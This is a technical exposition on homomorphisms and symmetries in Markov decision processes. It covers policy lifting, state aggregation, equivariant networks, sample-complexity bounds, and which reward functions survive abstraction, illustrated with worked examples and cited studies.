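Suppose a state has two doors, one with a prize of 1 behind it and the other with nothing, and opening either ends the process. A small process with one state and one action that earns 1 has the same optimal value. But if we map both doors to that action and lift the only policy, the agent opens each door half the time and earns 0.5 on average, because the small process doesn't distinguish between the doors. An agent with a full model of the original process could find the prize by looking one step ahead, but it would then be solving part of the original problem.

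The proof that an optimal policy lifts to an optimal policy used only the fact that each state-action pair has the same Q∗ as its image. A map that preserves Q∗ is therefore enough to transfer an optimal policy, even if it does not preserve rewards and transitions. It is not enough for suboptimal policies, because two pairs with the same Q∗ can have different values under such a policy.

### Continuous states and actions

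A robot's joint angles and the forces its motors apply vary continuously, so integrals replace sums over states and actions. A single next state usually has probability zero, so the transition condition must refer to sets of states. For every measurable set B of image states (one with a well-defined probability), the probability of entering B from (f(s), g_s(a)) must equal the probability of entering the set of states that f maps into B, starting from (s, a). Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that such a map preserves optimal values, by essentially the same induction as before.

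Lifting a policy is harder when infinitely many actions map to the same abstract action. Suppose an action is a push of up to a certain strength in any compass direction, and g_s keeps the strength but discards the direction. Every strength above zero corresponds to infinitely many pushes, so we can't divide its probability by the number of pushes. We can still require that, for any set β of abstract actions, the lifted policy chooses an action that maps into β with the same probability that π′ chooses an action in β.

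This requirement determines the probability of "a push of at least half strength, in any direction", but not of "a push towards the north-east". A policy needs a probability for that as well, and the probabilities of all such sets must be consistent with one another. We cannot simply give each set of actions the probability of its image, because the image of a measurable set need not be measurable, in which case it has no probability. Doing so would also count the same probability more than once. If a₁ and a₂ both map to an abstract action with probability 1, each would get probability 1, for a total of 2.

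Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues avoided the problem by lifting only deterministic policies, which only require picking one original action for each abstract action. They argued that this is not limiting because an optimal policy can generally be deterministic. However, their proof also assumes that g_s is one-to-one, so it covers maps that merge states and rename actions but not maps that merge actions. They left lifting random policies to later work.

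Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*. The policy π′ already gives an expected value to any function that depends only on the abstract action, such as the strength of the push. They use the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about linear functions, to extend this assignment to functions that also depend on the direction, without letting any expected value exceed the function's maximum. The Riesz representation theorem then guarantees that some probability distribution over the original actions produces these expected values, and this distribution is the lifted policy in state s. They also prove that any lifted policy has the same value as the policy it came from, as in the finite case.

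The proof establishes that a lift exists but gives no formula for it. In the push example, a designer doesn't need the theorem, because the agent can draw a strength from π′ and then either draw a direction at random or always push north. As written, the proof also requires g_s to be continuous, although the definition requires only measurability. Panangaden and colleagues cite a 1963 result by Varadarajan that applies to a broader class of spaces. The proof also handles one state at a time and does not show that the distributions it finds vary measurably from state to state. A policy must vary measurably for the probabilities of whole sequences of states and actions to be well defined.

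### Averages in place of blocks

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, try to preserve optimal policies without requiring blocks of equivalent states. In their scheme an abstract state u is a probability distribution ν(s | u) over the original states, and one original state may have weight in several abstract states. Once we fix a policy π, the original becomes a Markov chain. Zhao and colleagues call an abstract chain homomorphic to it if averaging over the original states and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then averaging, and if abstract rewards are averages of original rewards. They prove that abstract values are then averages too:

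V(u) = Σₛ ν(s | u) V^π(s)

The 0.918 in the table above is an average of this kind. It is the value of "always a₁" for an agent that is in s₂ with probability 0.8 and in s₃ with probability 0.2.

If every policy of the original has such an abstract chain, a policy that is best for the original also gives the highest abstract values. Zhao and colleagues also claim the converse, but that holds only if every original state has positive weight in some abstract state. If the agent never returns to its starting state, that state can have zero weight everywhere, and a bad choice there doesn't change any abstract value.

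The abstract chains exist for every policy if and only if each transition distribution P(s, a, ·) is a linear combination of the distributions ν(· | u). The minimum number of abstract states is therefore the number of linearly independent transition distributions. For example, if every transition distribution is one of two distributions or an even mixture of them, two abstract states are enough, however many states the original process has.

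The four-state process is a counterexample to Zhao and colleagues' claim that their condition is strictly weaker than a homomorphism. The two actions in s₁ have independent distributions over s₂ and s₃, and the two in s₂ have independent distributions over s₁ and s₄. These are four independent distributions for four states, so their method can't reduce the process, while the homomorphism reduces it to three states. Neither condition implies the other. A homomorphism can ignore differences between transitions that don't affect the reward, whereas their condition depends only on the transitions.

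Zhao and colleagues' method also never carries a policy back, because the abstract chain has no actions of its own. The algorithm searches among policies of the original process and uses the smaller chain to evaluate each one with less computation. In tests with 100 states, it reached the optimum when the number of abstract states met the condition. With 80, 50 or 20 per cent of that number, its performance oscillated and did not always reach the optimum. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in larger tasks the required number is close to the number of original states, so the abstract chain no longer saves computation. For those tasks they use a version that accepts some error.

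### Acting on old observations

*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) applies exact lifting to agents that receive their observations late. At each step, the agent sees the state from Δ steps earlier, which isn't enough on its own to predict what will happen next. The standard remedy is to augment the last observed state with the Δ actions taken since. This restores the Markov property, but the number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. The five-by-five board has 25 cells and four actions, so a delay of five steps gives 25 × 4⁵ = 25,600 augmented states.

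Lee and colleagues merge two augmented states if they lead to the same belief, which is a probability distribution over the agent's current state. In their example, an agent moves along a line, and each step adds its action and some random noise to its position. If the agent was last seen at −0.2 and then moved by 0.3, its expected position is 0.1. If it was last seen at 0 and then moved by 0.1, its expected position and spread are the same, so the two augmented states merge. The merged state keeps this belief but not where the agent was last seen or which actions it has taken since. They don't merge actions.

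If transitions are deterministic, each augmented state determines the current state. Lee and colleagues prove that the merger is then a homomorphism and that its image is the process without the delay. On the board, the 25,600 augmented states collapse to 25. The lifted policy computes the current cell by applying the last five moves to the last observed cell, then makes the move that would be best there without a delay. This lift is unique because the map doesn't merge actions.

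Random transitions can break the transition condition. Suppose the delay is two steps, "toss" sets a coin to heads or tails at random, and "wait" leaves it alone. An agent that has tossed and then waited has the same belief about the coin as one that has waited and then tossed: even odds. But the next observation shows the first agent the result of its toss, while the second agent sees its result one step later. If they can bet on the coin, the first agent is better off, so merging the two histories would lose a distinction that affects the reward. With a delay of one step, this problem does not arise, because the next observation is a draw from the shared belief. For random transitions in general, Lee and colleagues merge histories with similar beliefs and give a bound on the loss.

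Lee and colleagues' main experiments use six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged or four-legged body walk, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The version of the method used there assumes that the process without the delay is the image, rather than learning a map. It trains a policy for that process on past data, since late observations can still be matched to the actions taken at the time. It then trains the delayed agent's policy to agree with this one, alongside an existing method for delayed feedback called BPQL. The main experiments therefore test whether the process without the delay is a useful image, not whether a program can discover which histories to merge. In a separate comparison, they ran a version that does learn the map and counted the training steps it needed to match what the simpler version achieved in a million steps.

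The main experiments measured total reward per episode, averaged over five runs and over evaluations throughout a million steps of training, so the scores reflect the speed of learning as well as the final result. With a delay of 20 steps, the method had the highest average on all six tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored 4,089, compared with 2,861 for BPQL alone and 8,608 for a standard algorithm with no delay. With delays of 5 and 10 steps, a rival method, VDPO, did better on two of the six tasks, and the margin over BPQL was often small. On HalfCheetah with a delay of 5, the method scored 5,226 and BPQL scored 5,216.

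Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the actions in five of the tasks, at a delay of 10 steps. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the largest possible action, their method kept 65 to 84 per cent of its noise-free score. BPQL on its own kept 69 to 89 per cent, and it kept a larger share than their method on three of the five tasks.

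## Symmetry as a special case

The folded board and the four-state process both reduce because of a symmetry, a way of exchanging states and actions that leaves every reward and transition probability unchanged. Designers often notice symmetries at a glance, and most of the reductions that interested Ravindran come from them. He remarks that people tend to confuse symmetries with homomorphisms. Every symmetry gives a homomorphism, but some homomorphisms don't come from a symmetry.

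### Automorphisms and orbits

An automorphism is a homomorphism from a process to itself in which the state map f and all the action maps g_s are one-to-one. No states merge, so the transition condition needs no sum over a block:

P(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) = P(s, a, t)

The reward condition is unchanged. The reflection of the mirrored board, together with its exchange of actions, is an automorphism. So is the identity map, which leaves every state and action unchanged.

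The automorphisms of a process form a group, called its symmetry group, because applying one after another or reversing one gives another automorphism. The four-state process has four automorphisms. One exchanges s₂ with s₃ and, in every state, a₁ with a₂. Another exchanges only the two actions in s₄, which both leave the agent where it is. The other two are the identity and the combination of these two exchanges. Ravindran lists only the identity and the first exchange, but these are enough to produce the same reduction.

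The orbit of a state-action pair under a group G is the set of pairs that the automorphisms in G can map it to. Orbits do not overlap, so they partition the pairs. In the four-state process, the orbits are the same four blocks that the refinement algorithm found.

Ravindran proves that the orbits form a reward-respecting partition with the stochastic substitution property, so collapsing them gives a valid image, called the group-reduced image. Pairs in the same orbit have the same reward because automorphisms preserve rewards. For the transitions, suppose an automorphism with state map f carries the pair (s, a) to the pair (u, b). Then P(s, a, t) = P(u, b, f(t)) for every state t. Since f(t) is in the same orbit as t, f only rearranges the states within each orbit. Summing both sides over the states t in an orbit therefore shows that (s, a) and (u, b) have the same probability of entering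 it.

G does not have to contain every symmetry of the process. If a designer has noticed only some of them, the group generated by those symmetries still gives a valid image, though perhaps not the smallest.

### Reductions without a symmetry

A small example from Ravindran shows that the converse is false. The agent starts in a state S, where its only action leads to A, B or C. Each of these has a single action, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to a final state. If A, B and C are equally likely, any rearrangement of them is an automorphism, so they form one orbit and merge.

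If the three probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, in some order, no automorphism can exchange any two of A, B and C, because it has to preserve each probability. It must also fix S and the final state, so the only automorphism is the identity. A homomorphism can still merge A, B and C, because they behave alike afterwards and the total probability of entering the block {A, B, C} is still 1. Both versions have the same minimal image, a chain of three states.

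An automorphism has to preserve the probability of moving to each individual state, while a homomorphism only has to preserve the total probability of moving into each block. A homomorphism can therefore have a much smaller image. For example, one reduces the five-by-five board with a whole row of goals to five states, while the board's only nontrivial symmetry, left-right reflection, reduces it to 15.

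### Interchangeable objects

Exchanging two objects that play the same role in a problem is a symmetry, even if the exchange is not geometric. Ravindran describes such symmetries as permutations of state features that swap one object's features with another's.

His example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. Three disks can be arranged on the three pegs in 27 ways, so there are 81 states if the state also records which peg is the target. Because the pegs are interchangeable, all six permutations of them are then automorphisms, and the 81 states fall into 14 orbits.

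A reduction of this kind usually needs as many features as the original, so it does not shorten the description of the process. The obvious way to build the image is to list every pair and apply every member of the group to it, which can take a very long time. Ravindran gives a quicker method, adapted from one that Emerson and Sistla published in 1996 for checking concurrent programs:

1. Put a starting state into the image and into a queue.
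2. Take a state s from the queue. For each action a in s, skip the pair (s, a) if the image already has a pair from its orbit. Otherwise add it, with its reward.
3. For each state t to which a newly added pair can lead, look for a state in the image from the same orbit as t. If there is one, add P(s, a, t) to the probability of moving there. If not, add t to the image and the queue, and record the probability.
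4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

The method examines one state from each orbit the agent can reach, which is at most 14 of the puzzle's 81 states. Its running time is at best polynomial in the number of features and the size of the image, and at worst proportional to the number of state-action pairs in the original MDP.

*Efficiently Exploiting Symmetries in Real Time Dynamic Programming*, by Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, gives a planning algorithm that works with the original process and a list of its symmetries. The algorithm in effect solves the reduced process without building it, and it concentrates on the states found relevant through experience.

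### Finding symmetries

All these methods need someone to supply the symmetries. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) proves that finding them is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism, although existing solvers are fast on most graphs.

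We can find the automorphisms of an MDP by drawing it as a graph. We draw a point for every state and every state-action pair, connect each state to its pairs, and draw an arrow from each pair to each state it can lead to. We then label the arrows with probabilities and the pairs with rewards. The symmetries of this labelled graph are exactly the automorphisms of the MDP, so a program that finds graph symmetries can find them. We can also turn any graph into an MDP with the same symmetries.

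Symmetries are harder to find than the coarsest homomorphism. When a process's states and actions are listed explicitly, the refinement algorithm finds its coarsest homomorphism in polynomial time. The homomorphism condition uses only the total transition probability into each block, so the algorithm never has to construct the state map f. The condition on an automorphism, P(s, a, t) = P(u, b, f(t)), contains f itself. Someone who can list the whole process and only wants a smaller one is better off with refinement, which gives an image at least as small as any group-reduced image.

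In 2008, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran tested the approach with the graph solver nauty. On square grids with goals in two opposite corners, it found the expected fourfold symmetry. The search took almost half the time that the smaller model saved, but they report that the method still doubled the size of the largest grid they could solve in a given time.

Narayanamurthy and Ravindran's second test was a soccer game on a small grid, in which an attacker tries to carry the ball to a goal on the west side while a defender moves at random. The algorithm showed that swapping north and south was not a symmetry of the game, although it looks like one. Whenever the attacker runs into the defender, the game restarts from a fixed position that is not its own mirror image, so a collision and its mirror image lead to the same position instead of to mirrored ones. The researchers restored the symmetry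 by restarting the game from either the original position or its mirror image, with equal probability. The algorithm then also found symmetries they had not thought of, which exist because walking into a wall has the same effect as standing still.

The original game can be reduced without changing the rule by merging every position with its mirror image. From either of two merged positions, a collision has the same probability of leading to the block that contains the starting position, and all other transitions are mirror images. The merger therefore satisfies both conditions on a homomorphism, even though the restart rule breaks the symmetry. Similarly, unequal probabilities broke the symmetry for A, B and C without preventing the reduction.

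An obstacle or reward on only one side of the grid can break the reduction. Positions near it may no longer match their mirror images, and merging positions that don't match gives at best an approximate model.

### Networks with a built-in symmetry

In large problems, reinforcement learning usually represents a policy as a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes the state and outputs a probability for each action. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues build a known symmetry into the network, so that experience with one state-action pair also improves the policy for every other pair in its orbit.

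They start from the lifted policy. Two pairs in the same orbit have the same image, and lifting divides the image's probability among equally many actions in both states. So for any automorphism in the group,

π(f(s), g_s(a)) = π(s, a)

So the action probabilities in f(s) are the same as those in s, but reordered. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, as happens here.

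CartPole, a standard test problem, shows how to build such a network. The agent must balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Mirroring the system reverses the signs of all four values and swaps the left and right actions.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and then usually applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. If a symmetry g transforms the input by a matrix L_g and the output by a matrix K_g, the multiplication is equivariant when K_g W = W L_g for every g in the group. Averaging over the group turns any matrix into one that meets this condition:

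S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g, summed over all g in G

The simplest network for CartPole has a single layer, whose weight matrix W turns the four state variables into a score for each action. W has one row of four weights for "left" and another for "right". The symmetry condition requires the second row to be the negative of the first, and averaging enforces this by replacing the first row with half the difference between the two. Training then has to find four weights instead of eight, and what the network learns about a pole falling to the left also applies to a pole falling to the right.

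For larger layers, van der Pol and colleagues average many random matrices in this way and compute a basis from the results. The basis is a minimal set of matrices whose weighted sums give every equivariant matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients of the sum, so the layer stays equivariant, and stacking such layers gives an equivariant network. Before this, researchers had generally worked out equivariant layers by hand for each group.

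"MDP Homomorphic Networks" (2020) compared equivariant networks with ordinary ones that had about as many parameters. The tasks were CartPole, a chase on a seven-by-seven grid with four rotations, and the video game Pong, which can be flipped top to bottom. The equivariant networks learned fastest in all three. In Pong, they also learned faster than ordinary networks trained with mirrored data. The experiments measured learning speed rather than final skill, and the Pong runs covered only the first 15 million frames, whereas typical training takes 50 to 200 million. The advantage was much smaller in another game, Breakout, where only part of the network was equivariant.

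### How much data a symmetry saves

Experiments like these do not show how the saving depends on the size of the symmetry. In *Geometric Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, De Santi, Arangath Joseph and colleagues (2024) derived a rate for a problem in which the agent has to estimate an unknown quantity in every state, such as the level of a pollutant, instead of maximizing a reward. The agent moves through the process and takes noisy measurements. If states in the same block have the same level, the agent can pool their measurements and plan its route in the image.

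Let Φ be the number of image states divided by the number of original states. To find a way of sampling that is within ε of the best, measured by a bound on the estimation error, their algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at most as

(Φ|S|)^(3/2) / ε³

if the other quantities stay fixed. A symmetry that halves the number of states therefore reduces this bound by a factor of about 2.8. The result requires the homomorphism and the transition probabilities to be known in advance. All blocks must be the same size, and every fixed policy must eventually keep visiting all the states.

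De Santi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pollutant spreading from a central source and on a toy model of chemical toxicity. In the toy model, a compound is a string of up to five letters from A, B and C, and toxicity does not depend on their order. Merging strings that differ only in order reduces 363 states to 55, and the algorithm needed fewer samples to learn than a version that did not merge them. The theorem does not cover this improvement, because the merged blocks range widely in size, from one string for AAAAA to 30 for AABBC.

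This merger doesn't come from an automorphism either. The agent builds AB by adding a letter to A, and BA by adding one to B, so an automorphism that exchanged AB with BA would also have to exchange A with B, which may differ in toxicity.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts in episodes of H steps. They count the episodes in which its policy falls short of the best by more than ε. A 2015 theorem by Dann and Brunskill bounds this number, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

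H² C |S × A| ln(1/δ) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where C is the largest number of states that can follow any one pair. Mazouz and colleagues apply the theorem to the image. For a ring of N positions that looks the same after every rotation, the number of states falls by a factor of N, and so does the bound. They scale a known lower bound in the same way. The agent must know the group and the rewards, but not the transition probabilities.

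Their general formula sometimes overstates the saving. It divides the bound by the size of a state orbit, the size of an action orbit and a similar factor for C. On the mirrored board, the group has two members, and most cells and all four actions belong to orbits of two. The formula therefore divides the number of pairs by four, but folding the board only halves it, because a group with two members cannot put more than two pairs in one orbit. The formula also assumes that all state orbits have the same size. The board's diagonal cells are orbits of one, so its 25 cells reduce to 15, not 12.5. Neither problem affects the result for the ring.

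Mazouz and colleagues also measured how many training steps an agent needed on rings of different sizes, averaged over ten runs.

| Positions on the ring | Ordinary learning | Equivariant learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

The advantage grows with the size of the ring, as the bounds suggest, but not in proportion to N. It is far below N for rings of up to 35 positions and about twice N at 40, where ordinary learning almost fails. The bounds describe guarantees and worst cases, so they do not predict the ratio for a particular learning method.

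They also trained agents to solve Rubik's cubes. On the standard three-by-three cube, using symmetry made almost no difference. On a five-by-five cube, ordinary learning succeeded in 43 per cent of cases and a network like van der Pol and colleagues' in 81 per cent. A simpler method did about as well, at 84 per cent. It replaces each position with a fixed representative of its orbit before passing it to an ordinary network.

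Some symmetry groups are infinite. For example, an object that looks the same from every direction has a symmetry for every rotation. Panangaden and colleagues show how to collapse a process under such a continuous group. Mazouz and colleagues extend their upper bound to continuous spaces by counting the small regions needed to cover the image instead of counting its states. This requires rewards and transitions to vary smoothly and symmetries to preserve distances.

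### When someone prefers one side

Requiring a policy to be symmetric does not reduce the best achievable return under the reward that defined the symmetry, because symmetric outcomes earn the same reward. The requirement matters when someone cares which of those outcomes occurs.

In a corridor of four cells with an exit worth 1 at each end, the equation π(f(s), g_s(a)) = π(s, a) forces the policy in each cell to mirror the policy in the opposite cell. A deterministic policy that goes left from the second cell must go right from the third. If it goes right from the second, it must go left from the third, and an agent in either cell walks back and forth between them forever. The policy "always go left" reaches an exit from every cell but violates the constraint.

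Now suppose the person setting the goal wants the agent to use the left exit, and changes the reward for the right exit to 0. The reflection is no longer an automorphism, but a network built around it remains symmetric however long it trains. The agent's chance of reaching the left exit from any cell therefore equals its chance of reaching the right exit from the mirror-image cell. Averaged over the four starting cells, it can reach the left exit at most half the time, even with a stochastic policy. Nobody could have detected this limitation from the agent's scores while both exits were worth 1.

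A fifth cell in the middle would be its own mirror image, so the policy would have to give left and right equal probability there. A deterministic policy could therefore choose neither.

The designer can avoid the problem by including the desired exit in the state, as with the target peg in the Towers of Hanoi, and reflecting it with the rest of the state. The mirror image of "second cell, target left" is then "third cell, target right". The equation no longer relates the second cell to the third when both have the target on the left, so a symmetric policy can go left from both.

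## Which rewards survive the collapse and which are merged

A model that treats the corridor's two exits as one cannot represent a preference for the left exit. A simple test shows which rewards a given map can preserve. The test and this section's calculations on the four-state process follow directly from the definition of a homomorphism.

### Constant on every block

Take a homomorphism with state map f and action maps g_s. Let ρ be any reward on the state-action pairs of the original process, whether or not it is the one used to build the map. It defines a reward on the image if some function ρ′ satisfies

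ρ′(f(s), g_s(a)) = ρ(s, a)

for every pair. Such a function exists exactly when ρ is constant on every block of pairs. If two pairs in one block had different rewards, ρ′ would need two values at their common image. If each block has a single reward, ρ′ can take that value, and since the map reaches every pair of the image, this determines ρ′ completely. The transition condition does not mention rewards, so it still holds. The same map is therefore a homomorphism for ρ, and an optimal policy for ρ′ lifts to an optimal policy for ρ. Rewards that pass the test are surviving rewards.

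A reward that survives the collapse can be very different from the one used to build the map. Ravindran reduced the four-state process for a reward that favours reaching s₄. Suppose someone instead wants the agent to stay out of s₄, and gives a reward of 1 for every step taken from another state. This reward is constant on all four blocks, so the three-state image can express it. The best action in σ₂ is now α₁, which returns to σ₁ with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9, choosing α₁ gives a value of 5.40 from s₁, compared with 2.27 for α₂.

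The surviving rewards form a linear subspace of the space of all rewards, because adding two of them, or multiplying one by a number, gives another surviving reward. Choosing a surviving reward means choosing one number for each block, so the dimension of the subspace is the number of blocks, which is also the number of state-action pairs in the image. The four-state process has eight pairs in four blocks, so four of the eight dimensions survive. On the mirrored board, 50 of the 100 dimensions survive. For a given process and reward, the minimal image takes the least computation to solve, but it also preserves the fewest other rewards.

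If a reward depends on the next state, the test applies to its expected value. A reward of 1 for arriving in s₂ has an expected value of 0.8 if the agent takes a₁ in s₁ and 0.2 if it takes a₂, so it fails. A reward of 1 for arriving in either s₂ or s₃ has an expected value of 1 in both cases, so it passes. A reward that is the same for entering any state in a block always survives, because merged state-action pairs have the same probability of entering that block.

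### Counting visits

The same fact has a second form, in terms of how often the agent visits each pair. Suppose the agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution μ and follows a policy π. The occupancy x(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes a in s, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards:

V = Σ R(s, a) x(s, a)

Occupancies must satisfy a flow equation for each state t, because every visit to t either starts there or arrives from somewhere:

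Σₐ x(t, a) = μ(t) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s, a, t)

When the flow equations of all the states in a block areSummed, the transition probabilities on the right become block transition probabilities, which depend only on the image of (s, a). The result is the flow equation of the image, with x′(σ, α) equal to the sum of x(s, a) over the pairs that map to (σ, α). These totals are therefore a valid occupancy for the image. If ρ is constant on blocks, the totals are enough to compute its value. Otherwise the value may also depend on how the visits divide within a block, which the image does not record.

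The table gives the discounted visits for an agent that starts in s₁, with γ = 0.9. In every row the agent takes a₁ in s₂ and a₂ in s₃, as the optimal lifted policy does, and only its choice in s₁ varies.

| Choice in s₁ | Visits to s₂ | Visits to s₃ | Visits to σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0.859 | 0.215 | 1.074 |
| Each half the time | 0.537 | 0.537 | 1.074 |
| Always a₂ | 0.215 | 0.859 | 1.074 |

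At 0.8 per visit to σ₂, all three policies earn the 0.859 found earlier.

*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) defines homomorphisms directly on occupancies, as matrices T that turn every valid occupancy of one process into a valid occupancy of another. A related notion, the soft homomorphism, sends each state-action pair to a probability distribution over pairs of the other process. Its reward condition is R = TᵀR̂, where R̂ is the reward of the other process. If T adds up visits by block, R must be constant on each block.

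Liu and Li consider only square matrices T, so the new process has as many state-action pairs as the original. When T is invertible, every reward R has a matching R̂ and no two goals merge. However, the new process may have occupancies that correspond to no policy of the original, so solving it requires an extra constraint. With many-to-one maps, by contrast, every policy of the image lifts to the original, but some of the original's rewards have no counterpart in the image.

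### A goal that cancels out

Suppose someone likes the original reward but also prefers s₂ to s₃. She adds c to the reward for every action taken in s₂ and subtracts c for every action taken in s₃. With c = 0.3, the pairs (s₂, a₁) and (s₃, a₂), which share a block, earn 1.1 and 0.5. The pairs (s₂, a₂) and (s₃, a₁), which share another block, earn 0.5 and −0.1. The new reward fails the test because it differs between pairs in the same block.

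A strict algorithm would not merge these pairs. But a common way to handle pairs that don't quite match is to give the image their average reward, as Ravindran does in his definition of an approximate homomorphism. Here the bonus and the penalty cancel, so the averages are still 0.8 and 0.2, and the image is the same for every value of c.

The best policy for the new reward always takes a₁ in s₁, because this leads to s₂ with probability 0.8. The value of s₁ then satisfies

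V(s₁) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V(s₁))

which gives V(s₁) = 0.882 / 0.838, or 1.053. The image's best policy, lifted with an even split, takes a₁ and a₂ equally often in s₁. It visits s₂ and s₃ equally often, so the bonus and the penalty cancel again and the value is 0.859. Lifting allows any split, however, and one that always takes a₂ yields only 0.666.

| c | Best policy | Lift with an even split | Lift that always takes a₂ in s₁ |
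|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

Once c exceeds about 0.39, the best actions in s₂ and s₃ also change. Visits to s₂ are then valuable enough that the agent should try to return to s₁ and go round again, while the image's optimal policy is still to head for s₄.

The even split is the hardest case to notice. The image predicts a value of 0.859 from s₁, and an agent that follows the lifted policy in the original process earns 0.859 on average. Comparing predicted and actual scores therefore doesn't reveal that a better policy exists. A person with the opposite preference, c = −0.3, would get the same image, policy and score.

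### Failing the test without losing the goal

Some rewards fail the test and yet lose nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. Besides multiplying all rewards by a positive number, one can choose any function Φ on states, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Designers use this technique, called potential-based shaping, to guide a learning program towards a distant goal.

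Shaping works because the added terms cancel along any path. The first step's +γΦ(s₁) cancels the second step's −Φ(s₁) once the latter is discounted, and so on, until only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the starting state. Every policy's value from s therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the process.

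In the four-state process with the original reward, let Φ be 0.5 in s₂ and 0 elsewhere. The expected rewards in s₁ become 0.36 for a₁ and 0.09 for a₂. Those in s₂ fall to 0.3 and −0.3, while those in s₃ stay at 0.2 and 0.8. Three of the four blocks now contain unequal rewards, but both actions in s₁ still have a value of 0.859, a₁ is still best in s₂, and a₂ is still best in s₃. Because the refinement algorithm starts from the rewards, it would merge only the two actions in s₄ and return a model with four states and seven state-action pairs, instead of three states and four pairs.

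Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason not to treat a shaped reward as a new goal. A learning program that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the plain reward but starts with Q estimates based on the potential. Under a broad class of policies, the two programs' behaviour is indistinguishable, so the potential is in effect an initial guess about which states are valuable.

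This suggests a wider test: look for a potential Φ that makes the shaped reward

ρ(s, a) + γ Σₜ P(s, a, t) Φ(t) − Φ(s)

constant on every block. If there is one, we can solve the image for the shaped reward, and the lifted policy is optimal for ρ too. The equations are linear in the values of Φ, so a standard solver can settle the question. In the four-state process, the wider test admits five dimensions of rewards instead of four. Potentials that are equal in s₂ and s₃ add nothing new, because they keep every surviving reward constant on blocks. Only the difference between Φ(s₂) and Φ(s₃) adds a dimension.

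The +c/−c reward fails even this test, but shaping can move the difference between s₂ and s₃ into s₁. With Φ(s₂) = c, Φ(s₃) = −c and Φ = 0 elsewhere, shaping removes the bonus and penalty from s₂ and s₃, and in s₁, a₁ now earns 0.54c and a₂ earns −0.54c. States s₂ and s₃ have matching rewards again and can merge. The preference is about the choice in s₁, so the image only has to keep those two actions separate. It needs three states and five state-action pairs, while running the refinement algorithm on the unshaped reward gives four states and seven pairs for the same preference.

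### A reward function is not yet a goal

Different reward functions can call for the same behaviour, so we need to decide what counts as keeping a goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise way to do so. For any object that can be computed from a reward function, such as its set of optimal policies, two reward functions are in the same class if they produce the same object. The paper calls this grouping the object's invariance partition. When the object is the set of optimal policies, someone who only wants an optimal policy can accept any reward function in the same class as the true one.

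For the set of optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues characterize the classes exactly. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

R₂(s, a) + γ Σₜ P(s, a, t) Ψ(t) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every pair, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. Ψ serves as the optimal value function of the new reward. Shaping satisfies this condition, and so do many changes that are not shaping. For instance, lowering the reward for (s₂, a₂) from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a bad action worse and leaves every optimal policy optimal.

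The change does affect comparisons between suboptimal policies. One such policy takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in both s₂ and s₃, while its mirror image takes a₂ in s₁ and a₁ in both s₂ and s₃. The two had equal values before the change, but now the mirror image is better because it never uses (s₂, a₂). Skalse and colleagues note that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the order of all policies rather than only the set of best ones.

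| Change to the original reward | Constant on blocks? | Same order of all policies? | Same optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shape with Φ(s₂) = 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower the reward for (s₂, a₂) to 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Add 0.3 in s₂ and subtract 0.3 in s₃ | No | No | No |

The three-state image for the original reward yields a policy in all four cases. Lifting that policy by splitting probability evenly among the actions that map to the same action in the image gives an optimal policy in every case except the last. A goal therefore survives if its reward is constant on blocks. This is the easiest condition to check, but it is stricter than most people need.

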